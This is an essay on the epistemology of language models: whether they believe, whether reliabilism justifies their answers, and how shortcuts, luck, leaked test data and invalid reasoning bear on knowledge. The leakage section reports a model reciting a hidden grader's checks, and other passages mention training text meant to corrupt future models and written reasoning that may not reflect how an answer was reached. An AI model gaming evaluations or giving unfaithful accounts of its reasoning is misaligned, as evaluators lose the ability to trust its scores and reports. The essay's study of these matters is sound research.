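Another response to Radford is that the examinee, Kate, both knows the date and believes it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, distinguish two senses of "believe". An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses, while a dispositional belief is information available to the mind for endorsement. People who are asleep still know that seven plus five is twelve, so knowledge cannot require occurrent belief. Rose and Schaffer hold that it requires only dispositional belief, and that Kate has this throughout the exam.

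An obvious objection is that Kate does not endorse the date even when the exam requires it. Rose and Schaffer reply that something can mask a disposition without removing it. A carefully packed glass is still fragile, even though it does not shatter when struck. They argue that Kate's panic similarly masks her disposition to endorse the date.

Rose and Schaffer also repeated the survey about Kate, asking each person both questions. At first the result favoured Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, since 18 of 35 people said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it. Rose and Schaffer then reworded the belief question, explaining that Kate still believed the date if it remained stored in her mind, even if she could not retrieve it. With this wording, 61% said that she both knew and believed it. The new wording comes close to telling people what to answer, as Rose and Schaffer partly acknowledge.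 They therefore tried a subtler version, which added a student who had studied as hard as Kate but was asleep during the exam, and asked about his beliefs first. This time 47% said that Kate both knew and believed the date, and 19% still said that she knew it without believing it.

Whether masking explains the model's behaviour depends on why it answers "no". If it also answers "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and to most other questions of that form, the format is probably masking what it would otherwise report, as in Kate's case. If it gets the other capitals right but keeps giving a different city for Mongolia's, it has two conflicting dispositions rather than one that is masked, which makes it more like Juliet. Rose and Schaffer think that cases like hers are unclear for both knowledge and belief. They replaced Juliet with a morally neutral character, a professor who thinks on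 reflection that it is Saturday but acts as if it were Wednesday. The most common answer, at 37%, was that he neither knew nor believed that it was Saturday.

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, draw a related distinction between thin and thick belief. Thin belief only requires representing something as true and storing it as information. Thick belief requires more, such as an emotional commitment to its truth, open agreement with it or acting in ways that make sense if it is true. In one of their examples, a physics student named Stewart explains perfectly in an exam why the earth goes round the sun, but outside class he holds on to his parents' teaching that the earth is the centre of the universe. They argue that knowledge entails only thin belief. They add that it sounds odd to say that a computer "believes" the information it represents, but much less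 odd to say that "on some level" it thinks so.

### Having information and being able to use it

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel prefer to explain their cases without thin belief. They follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A juggler can have the capacity to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. They suggest that knowing something similarly requires only having the information stored and available to guide action, while believing it requires using it fairly consistently. Ben has the capacity to recall that the bridge is closed, even though he tends to forget.

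Other philosophers have defended similarly minimal views. Robert Stalnaker treats knowledge in terms of information available to guide action. John Hyman, whom Antognazza discusses, defines it as the ability to be guided by the facts. Such views needn't mention belief. They imply that an encyclopedia lacks knowledge because it cannot act on what it contains, while the self-contradicting model might have it despite its denials.

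In one sense, though, any model is "able" to produce any answer, including every wrong one, because sampling gives every token some probability, however small. That kind of ability is not enough for knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel face the same problem with Kate, and they assume that she wrote "1603" because of the right kind of trace from her earlier studying. Likewise, the model would have to produce "Ulaanbaatar" because of what its weights have retained about Mongolia. It should also be able to use this information for more than completing one sentence, for example when asked which city to fly to for a meeting with the Mongolian government. If the right city appears only after one particular string of words, it is doubtful that the information is available to guide anything.

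A developer could then change the model's tendencies without changing this capacity. Fierro and colleagues describe systems with a "belief bank", an added component that records a model's answers, searches for the most consistent set and feeds earlier answers back to the model. If such a component stopped the model from denying that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel could say that the system had come to believe something the model already knew.

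### Which kind of belief is in doubt

Rose and Schaffer agree with Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel that Kate has the date in memory and cannot consciously recall it. They disagree about whether to call this belief, which is partly a dispute about words. If belief requires consistent use of information, Kate knows the date without believing it, so the first premise of the opening argument is false. If belief is only stored information, her case does not refute the first premise, but the second premise then has to mean that it is doubtful whether models store information as true.

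Critics often doubt that models have beliefs because models contradict themselves, have no feelings and do not care whether they are right. These are reasons to deny that models have thick beliefs. Someone who concludes from them that models know nothing has switched between two senses of "belief", unless they can also show that knowledge requires the thick kind.

A sceptic can still challenge the claim that models have thin beliefs. The model's weights might record only that people often write "Ulaanbaatar" after "the capital of Mongolia is", which is information about text, not about Mongolia. Paul's instrumental beliefs, which are states that guide successful word generation, would not satisfy this sceptic, because they too might carry information only about text. The minimal view faces the same challenge, because a model cannot know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital just by having information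 about text.

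## Reliability as a source of justification

Suppose a language model believes, at least in the thin sense, that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama. On the traditional analysis, this belief must also be justified to be knowledge. A person might defend it by mentioning a visit or a guidebook, but the model usually cannot say where it got the information. This is less of a problem under process reliabilism, where justification depends on how a belief was formed and not on what the believer can say in its defense.

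In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) argued that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are bad ways of forming beliefs because they often lead to error, and that perception, memory and sound reasoning are good ways because they mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing that it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

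By a process Goldman means a procedure that turns inputs, such as sights or earlier beliefs, into new beliefs. It has to be a type of procedure, which can run many times, because a single event has no meaningful success rate. For a process type T in an environment E, the success rate is

R(T, E) = (true beliefs that T produces in E) / (all beliefs that T produces in E).

According to Goldman, a belief is justified if a high enough proportion of the beliefs produced by the same process are true. He gives no exact threshold, because he thinks the ordinary notion of justification is vague on this point. The threshold is below 100%, so a justified belief can be false. He also leaves open whether to count only the beliefs a process actually produces or also those it would produce in other realistic circumstances.

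On this view, reliability is one of several conditions for knowledge. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* keeps the truth and belief conditions of the traditional analysis, requires that a reliable process produced the belief, and adds a condition to rule out Gettier cases.

### Why the theory suits language models

Goldman does not assume that people with justified beliefs can state a justification, or even that they have one to state. If someone learned a fact from excellent evidence and later forgot the evidence, the belief is still justified if memory preserved it. Goldman also thinks that animals and young children have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from. A model is in some ways like the person who forgot the evidence, because its training text changed its weights but it no longer has the text.

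Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models have reliabilist justification because they reliably pass on information that people have already found good reasons for. But Hila thinks that knowledge also requires a reflective grasp of those reasons, which models lack. Goldman requires much less, holding that people can know something without knowing that they know it.

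Reliabilism also lets researchers measure justification. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if you believe whatever a model tells you, your chance of forming a true belief equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. This concerns the user's justification, but if the model has beliefs and its answers express them, the same accuracy also measures how reliably the model forms true beliefs.

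The reliability requirement needs refining for answers that a model reaches through a chain of thought. Good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the premises are justified.

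Long chains of reasoning cause trouble for this rule. Suppose a model reasons in ten steps, each of which has a 95% chance of being right if the steps before it were. If any mistake makes the answer wrong, the answer has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. Yet every step is reliable, so the rule counts the answer as justified. Goldman acknowledges the problem in a note and replies that the ordinary notion of justification developed without attention to such cases. For a model, it seems better to treat the whole chain as one process and measure how often the final answers are right. This also gives the model credit for correcting its own mistakes along the way.

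### The generality problem

To apply the theory, we have to decide which type of process produced a belief. Every belief comes from many types of process at once, and these types can have very different success rates. This is called the generality problem. The invented figures below all concern one correct answer, "Okayama", which a model gave when asked where the Koraku-en Garden is.

| Process type | Answers | Correct | Success rate |
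|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by this model | 10,000 | 7,600 | 76% |
| Answers about famous places | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Answers sampled at high temperature about Japan | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| This one answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If the threshold is 90%, the model's belief is justified when classed as an answer about a famous place, but not when classed as an answer by this model or as a high-temperature answer about Japan. Narrowing the type to a single member doesn't help, because its success rate would be either 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then be justified, including a lucky guess, and every false one would be unjustified.

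Goldman thinks people naturally use broad types of process, and he tentatively suggests that the right types are content-neutral, meaning they do not depend on what the beliefs are about. Otherwise, believing whatever the Pope asserts would be a perfectly reliable process if the Pope were infallible. Goldman does not think this would make the resulting beliefs justified.

This rule excludes types such as "famous places" and "Japan" but allows types such as "answers by this model". Under that broad type, the model's belief about the capital of France is exactly as justified as its belief about the mayor of a small village, which is hard to accept. A better content-neutral type might be "answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.9". This resembles Goldman's own distinction between clear and hazy memories, and it could distinguish the two beliefs without referring to their content.

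Another approach is to assess a process's reliability in similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which concerns situations close to the one in question. Stefan Buijsman proposes a local test for justification. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the test as requiring reliability only in circumstances similar to the actual one, across a range wide enough to show that the output is not right by accident.

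GPT-4's answers about balancing a ball on a box show how this could work. Its success rate is 100% if the range covers only the original wording, but at most 60% (12 out of 20) if it also covers the version with "sphere" and "cube". But someone still has to decide how similar two questions must be to fall in the same range. The Koraku-en question resembles questions about other gardens, other places in Okayama, and other pairs of places with nearly the same name, and a model may do much worse on the last group.

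### Whether the inside of a model settles the type

A model's architecture does not settle whether all its answers come from the same process. The same network computes every answer, but every human belief comes from a brain, and people still distinguish perception from wishful thinking. The architecture also leaves out the sampling temperature. Lowering it can make the same network right more often, so a model's reliability depends partly on how the program uses the weights.

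The routes that information takes inside a network are a more promising way to tell processes apart. If a model used one mechanism to retrieve facts and another to make up something plausible, it would be natural to count these as two processes, as Goldman does with memory and guesswork. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall. It finds that leading models encode nearly all the facts tested but fail to recall many of them.

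Defining a type as "answers in which recall succeeded" would guarantee its reliability, since all such answers are correct by definition. Researchers would need to identify successful recall from activity in the network without first checking whether the answer is true. Even then, they could describe the same mechanism as retrieving facts, locations or the locations of Japanese gardens, and the success rate might differ for each description. Looking inside a model can therefore show that some answers come from different processes, but not how broadly to describe each process.

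Some philosophers hold that which answers count toward a model's reliability depends on the context. A developer choosing between two models wants the success rate over all answers, while a tourist planning a trip cares about answers on places to visit. This works well for deciding whether to trust a model, but it is less satisfying as an account of whether the model's own belief is justified, because the belief's justification would then depend on who was asking.

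### How often current models are right

SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark from Google, consists of 1,000 short factual questions on subjects such as politics, science, sport and geography. Models answer them from what they learned in training, without searching the web. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The questions were chosen from those that earlier models had found difficult, so these figures do not mean that Gemini 3 Pro gets more than a quarter of everyday questions wrong.

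Accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to answer. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time when models received only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

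The new instruction makes it easier to compare how many facts models can produce, but it is less suited to measuring justification. Guesswork is one of Goldman's examples of an unreliable process, and someone who is told to guess need not believe the answer they give. Adding the instruction to the prompt may therefore change which type of process a researcher is measuring.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced another benchmark designed to penalise wrong guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so declining to answer loses no points.

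At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, with 68% of all questions correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with 54 points to Fable's 46. The results also include a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%.

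From these figures one can work out how often the two leading models were right when they gave a definite answer. Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, it therefore got 68/(68 + 22), or about 76%, right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, if a is the percentage correct, then

a − 0.11 × (100 − a) = 54,

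so a is about 59, and about 5% of its responses were incorrect. It was right in about 93% of its definite answers.

This second calculation fits Goldman's theory better, because his ratio counts the beliefs a process produces, not the questions asked. If a model forms no belief when it declines to answer, declining does not make it less reliable. Fable produced more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon was more reliable. With a threshold of 90%, only Gemini's answers would be justified, at least if "answers to difficult factual questions" is the right type.

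Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When it launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than incorrect ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The later version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from about 0 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

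### Gathering evidence of reliability

A benchmark result is a sample, and statisticians can say how far a sample is likely to mislead. Grote and colleagues explain that a model's success rate on test questions is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future questions from the same source. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of a large error. If a is the true accuracy, â is the success rate in the test and N is the number of independently drawn questions, then

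P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

With 1,000 questions, the probability that the test result is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%.

The guarantee fails if the developers used the test questions to train or choose the model. Epoch AI suspects this kind of contamination affected Qwen3-Max-Instruct's results on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that leaked questions have not distorted its results much.

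The guarantee also doesn't cover questions from a different source, such as a tourist's questions, which are not a random sample from either benchmark. Vandenburgh notes that machine learning models often do worse in real use than on carefully prepared test data, so a good test result may not be enough to show that a model is reliable.

Computational reliabilism is a theory of what further evidence users should look for. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. On their view, a user can be justified in trusting a system without understanding how it works inside, as long as there is good evidence that it produces correct results. Grote and colleagues list four sources of such evidence:

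- verification and validation, which include formal methods and benchmark tests;
- robustness analysis, which tests the system under varied conditions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

A travel company that wanted to use a model to answer visitors' questions could follow the list by testing the model on questions about Japanese gardens, repeating them in other words and languages, recording complaints, and asking local guides to check a sample of answers. If the model confused Okayama's Koraku-en with Tokyo's Koishikawa Korakuen whenever a question was in French, the company would find out from the second step even if the model had done well on the first.

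Grote and colleagues see two weaknesses in the theory. Nobody has a good mathematical explanation of why large neural networks work as well as they do on new cases, so formal methods offer few guarantees. And a record of successful use is useful evidence only if people in the field agree on what counts as proper use. Judges disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk, for example, so the theory may presuppose the standards it should help to provide. The travel company's task is easier because everyone agrees on how to check where a garden is. Good results can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong features of its input, and many reliabilists would object to this only if it made the model less accurate in use.

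These four kinds of evidence help users decide whether to trust a model. In Goldman's basic theory, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody has tested the process, so justification doesn't depend on this evidence. His critics think this makes justification too easy to get.

### The clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he has no reason to think the belief is true. Most people judge that the belief is not justified. If they are right, reliability is not enough for justification. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this among the three most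 important problems for Goldman's theory.

Goldman had already discussed a related case. Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at that age and his memories are false. They are lying, but Jones has no way of telling, and he goes on believing his memories. Goldman agrees that these beliefs are not justified, although a reliable process produced them. He therefore added a condition that the believer must have had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he would have stopped trusting the memories if he had thought properly about what his parents said.

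A reliabilist can similarly say that Norman should have distrusted a belief that had no apparent source, because any ordinary adult has heard of people who claimed to be clairvoyant and were wrong. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance. If so, a reliabilist can accept that Norman's belief is justified and compare him to a young child, who trusts her eyes without any evidence that eyesight is reliable. Many people find this hard to accept, because Norman is an adult who is able to ask where his belief came from.

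Like Norman, a language model produces correct answers without first establishing that it is a reliable source. But like Jones, it has evidence against its own reliability, because its training text includes many reports that language models invent facts. This evidence is weak for most questions about famous places, since the same reports suggest that models usually get them right. It is much stronger for the name of a village mayor. Under Goldman's extra condition, the model's belief about the garden might therefore be justified but not its belief about the mayor, even if both are true.

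A developer could also recreate Jones's situation. Suppose the model's instructions falsely state that its training data on Japanese gardens was full of mistakes. If the model ignores this and confidently answers "Okayama", its answer is as accurate as before, but on Goldman's revised theory it is not justified, because the model could have taken the warning into account, as current models plainly can. Calibration concerns whether they can also tell which of their own answers are likely to be right.

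### The deceived twin

Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection in 1983. A demon could deceive a twin of yours by giving her exactly the same experiences you have had. She would believe that she has hands and that it is raining, and she would nearly always be wrong. Her perception would be unreliable, yet she seems as justified in her beliefs as you are in yours. If so, justification does not require reliability.

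Two ideas in Goldman's paper could answer this objection, although he introduced them for a different case, in which a kindly demon makes people's wishful beliefs come true. We could judge a process only by how it performs in natural environments, meaning those that nobody has arranged to agree or conflict with people's beliefs. Or we could judge it by how reliable it is in our world, even when the person using it lives in an imaginary one. Either way, the twin's beliefs are justified, because perception works well both in natural environments and in our world.

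A model can have a deceived twin too. Suppose a demon in another world writes the same text, word for word, that developers used to train a model in ours, but almost all of it is false in that world. A twin trained on the demon's text ends up with the same weights and gives the same answers as the original, but is nearly always wrong. Is the twin as justified as the original?

People sympathise with the human twin because the world looks the same to her as it does to us, and she responds to it sensibly. Those who doubt that the world looks any way to a language model have less reason to sympathise with the model's twin. The objection gives them no reason to think that a model's justification depends on anything besides its reliability. It still gives a reason to those who think that a model can respond well or badly to its evidence.

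Goldman's two ideas are also harder to apply to models. People wrote the training text, and some of them wrote it to mislead readers or even to corrupt future models, so a model has no natural environment in the way that eyesight does. Measuring reliability in our world avoids this difficulty. However, Goldman suggests that we call beliefs in imaginary cases justified when they come from processes that we already regard as reliable, or from very similar ones. People have long regarded memory as reliable, but they disagree about text generation. If a process's reputation decided whether the beliefs it produces are justified, a very accurate model could lack justification merely because people did not yet trust it.

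If we use actual success rates instead, reliability also depends on when the model is asked. The world can change while a model's weights stay the same, as with the name of Kazakhstan's capital, so its success rate on questions about current affairs falls. Its answers about the location of Koraku-en would stay reliable for much longer, because gardens rarely change location.

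## Correct answers reached for the wrong reasons

A belief can come from a reliable process and still be true only by luck. Vandenburgh retells Bertrand Russell's example of someone who glances at a stopped clock that reads 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The belief is justified, because reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, and it happens to be true. But they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute later. Most philosophers deny that this person knows what time it is.

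A language model can be right by luck even when it learned from accurate sources. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model trained in 2018 that answers "Astana" today is right, and it learned the name from accurate pages. But that answer was wrong for three years, and it is right now only because the government restored the old name.

### Where luck comes in

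According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, epistemologists agreed almost universally until this century that this kind of luck, called veritic luck, rules out knowledge. It occurs when a belief is true by luck, given the evidence for it. Evidential luck, which is luck in having the evidence, is compatible with knowledge. For example, a detective who happens to overhear a confession can still know who committed the crime.

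The stopped clock shows the right time only by coincidence, because the usual link between clocks and the time has broken. Luck can also lie in the surroundings. In an example Goldman published in 1976, Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. He doesn't realise that the area is full of fake barns, which are just fronts that look real from the road. He happens to be looking at a real barn, and it causes his belief in the usual way, but he would have been fooled almost anywhere else nearby.

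Vandenburgh describes a similar case, in which a medical model detects Covid-19 but also mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. This hardly matters where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid-19 is lucky, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis.

Finally, luck can be part of the process itself. This happens when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer.

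### The Covid X-ray models

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore perfectly predicted the right answer during training.

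The networks did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the Spanish images, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it.

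They then made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs. They also marked the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is left or right, which had a different style in each collection. Patients' positions differed too, with the shoulders closer to the top edge in the Covid images. (Vandenburgh's summary has this the wrong way round, which does not affect the argument.)

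Editing the images confirmed that these features mattered. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of Covid in the negative image rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds). Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised the odds by a factor of about 700. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

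They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They warned that testing a model at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so this shortcut will work at both hospitals if more men than women have Covid at each. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular public collection of Covid X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

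### Reliable models that give no knowledge

These networks were unreliable at new hospitals, so a reliabilist can explain what was wrong with them. Vandenburgh imagines a version that is highly accurate in use but still relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. A doctor who believes its diagnoses has mostly true beliefs, and on Goldman's theory they are justified. Vandenburgh argues that the doctor still does not know that a patient has Covid, because a healthy patient in the same position might have received the same diagnosis.

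Reading a clock normally tracks the truth, even if it fails on one occasion, whereas this process doesn't. Vandenburgh therefore thinks it is more like relying on purely statistical evidence, such as blaming a bus company for a crash because it runs most of the buses in the city. In an extreme case, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, but its answers provide no information about any particular patient.

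Using an irrelevant feature does not always make an answer lucky, however. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0. If x is 1, then z is either 1 or 1.3. The value of y affects the calculation but never the answer, which is always right. Finding an irrelevant feature inside a model is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that its answers are lucky. What matters for Vandenburgh is safety, the condition that the belief could not easily have been false.

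It can also be hard to say which features are irrelevant. Some models tell gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the background. Birdwatchers reasonably use habitat as a clue too, because gulls often live near water, but a birdwatcher who went by the water alone would not know that a particular bird was a gull. The style of the markers on an X-ray has no such connection with a virus. It matched the diagnosis only because of how researchers had put the images together.

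Vandenburgh adds that people should not stop investigating a claim, or act on it, until they know it is true, and concludes that such a model does not deserve trust. This step is more doubtful, since doctors often must start treatment when a diagnosis is only probable. But someone can reject this step and still accept that the doctor lacks knowledge.

### The user's knowledge and the model's

Vandenburgh's argument is about what users know. An X-ray network only sorts images, so few people would say it has beliefs, let alone knowledge. It is more natural to ask whether a language model knows something, as well as whether its user does, and the two answers can differ.

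Suppose a model has sound information about the Koraku-en Garden and tells a tourist that it is in Okayama. The tourist picked the model at random from ten travel apps, and the other nine make up their answers. The tourist is then in Henry's position among the fake barns, even if the model knows where the garden is. If instead the model guesses correctly and the tourist confirms the answer on a good map, the tourist knows where the garden is but the model does not.

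### Shortcuts in language models

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, which scored 84% on the standard test. They suspected that the models used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The shortcut correctly gives "yes" for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply the second. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

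"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether language models use a shortcut to judge if one sentence follows from another. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words in the second sentence also appear in the first. The paper introduced a test called HANS, in which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it often fail. On the examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. So when BERT correctly judged that a sentence such as "The actor paid the judge" followed from another sentence containing the same words, it probably did not know that it followed.

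The models could do better with different training data. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on the test. Other remedies have worked less well. In *UNMASK* (2026), a retrained BERT scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three types of misleading example, and a training method meant to discourage shortcuts raised those scores to about 55%, 19% and 35%. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about today's models.

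In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a different shortcut in newer models. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same grammatical pattern. They trained three open models on artificial data in which each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another type of fact.

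The same model gave the expected answer to only 13% of the scrambled sentences, so the Paris example is not typical. Shaib and colleagues also designed the data to encourage the shortcut. Their experiment shows that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but it didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Leaked test questions

A model may also answer a test question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, text predictors not yet turned into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 tests, and could keep writing after answering. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which were in the prompt.

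Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their official solutions. In one of them it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average score over the 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

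Finished assistants also show signs of leaks. In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, but the instructions did not specify how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden grading program checked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in a missing answer option more often for established tests than for newly written ones, which suggests that they had memorised some of the older questions.

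A model that learned a fact from a leaked test may still know it, just as someone who learned from a quiz book that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia knows that it is. The leak mainly affects what the testers know, because they use the score to judge how the model will do on new questions, and a score based on recall is poor evidence of that. If they conclude from the score that the model will do well on new questions, and it does, they were right by luck.

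### Right answers with invalid working

Current models usually write out their reasoning, so researchers can check whether a correct answer comes with a valid argument. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems. The final answer was correct for 117, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those cases. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. A typical fault was assuming that a pattern found in a few examples always held.

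The standard was strict, since one gap or slip made a whole solution unsound. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to separate fatal defects from minor ones. The panel judged solutions by a newer model, nemotron-3-super, to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. Solutions with the right answer averaged 0.99 defects, of which only 0.17 were fatal, while those with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal.

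The most detailed evidence on recent leading models comes from Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They gave 79 very hard physics questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find the first false step in each solution, they combined the judgements of physicists with those of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 also judged its own solutions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. Most of the errors did little harm:

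- eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected;
- seven were in side remarks;
- seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that did not change the answer;
- two left the answer without a valid argument.

One of these two solutions was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question asked whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but it had argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The other solution was to a question about how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that all the values except zero come in identical pairs, and counted zero and one such pair. The two values in that pair are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the total of three was right.

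These two answers closely resemble Gettier cases, but many of the other 22 may not. After Gettier's article, some philosophers proposed that knowledge cannot rest on any false belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with an example why this is too strict. Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. She has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but he has sold it. She is also sitting with Brown in a café in Barcelona. One of her two grounds is false, but she doesn't need it, so she still knows that the claim is true.

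Similarly, a model can still know its answer despite a false side remark if the rest of its argument is enough to support the answer. The seven numerical and algebraic mistakes are less clear, because a model may have used the false step even though correcting it would not have changed the answer. On this reading, between two and nine of the 154 right answers were lucky. That share is far below the half that Guo and colleagues found unsound, but they also counted gaps in an argument, which Yeadon and colleagues did not.

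All this assumes that the written working shows how the model reached its answer, but it may not. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) concludes that models lack knowledge when they act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and compares them to people in Gettier cases. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can reach an answer by a sound process and then explain it badly.

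### Whether luck always matters

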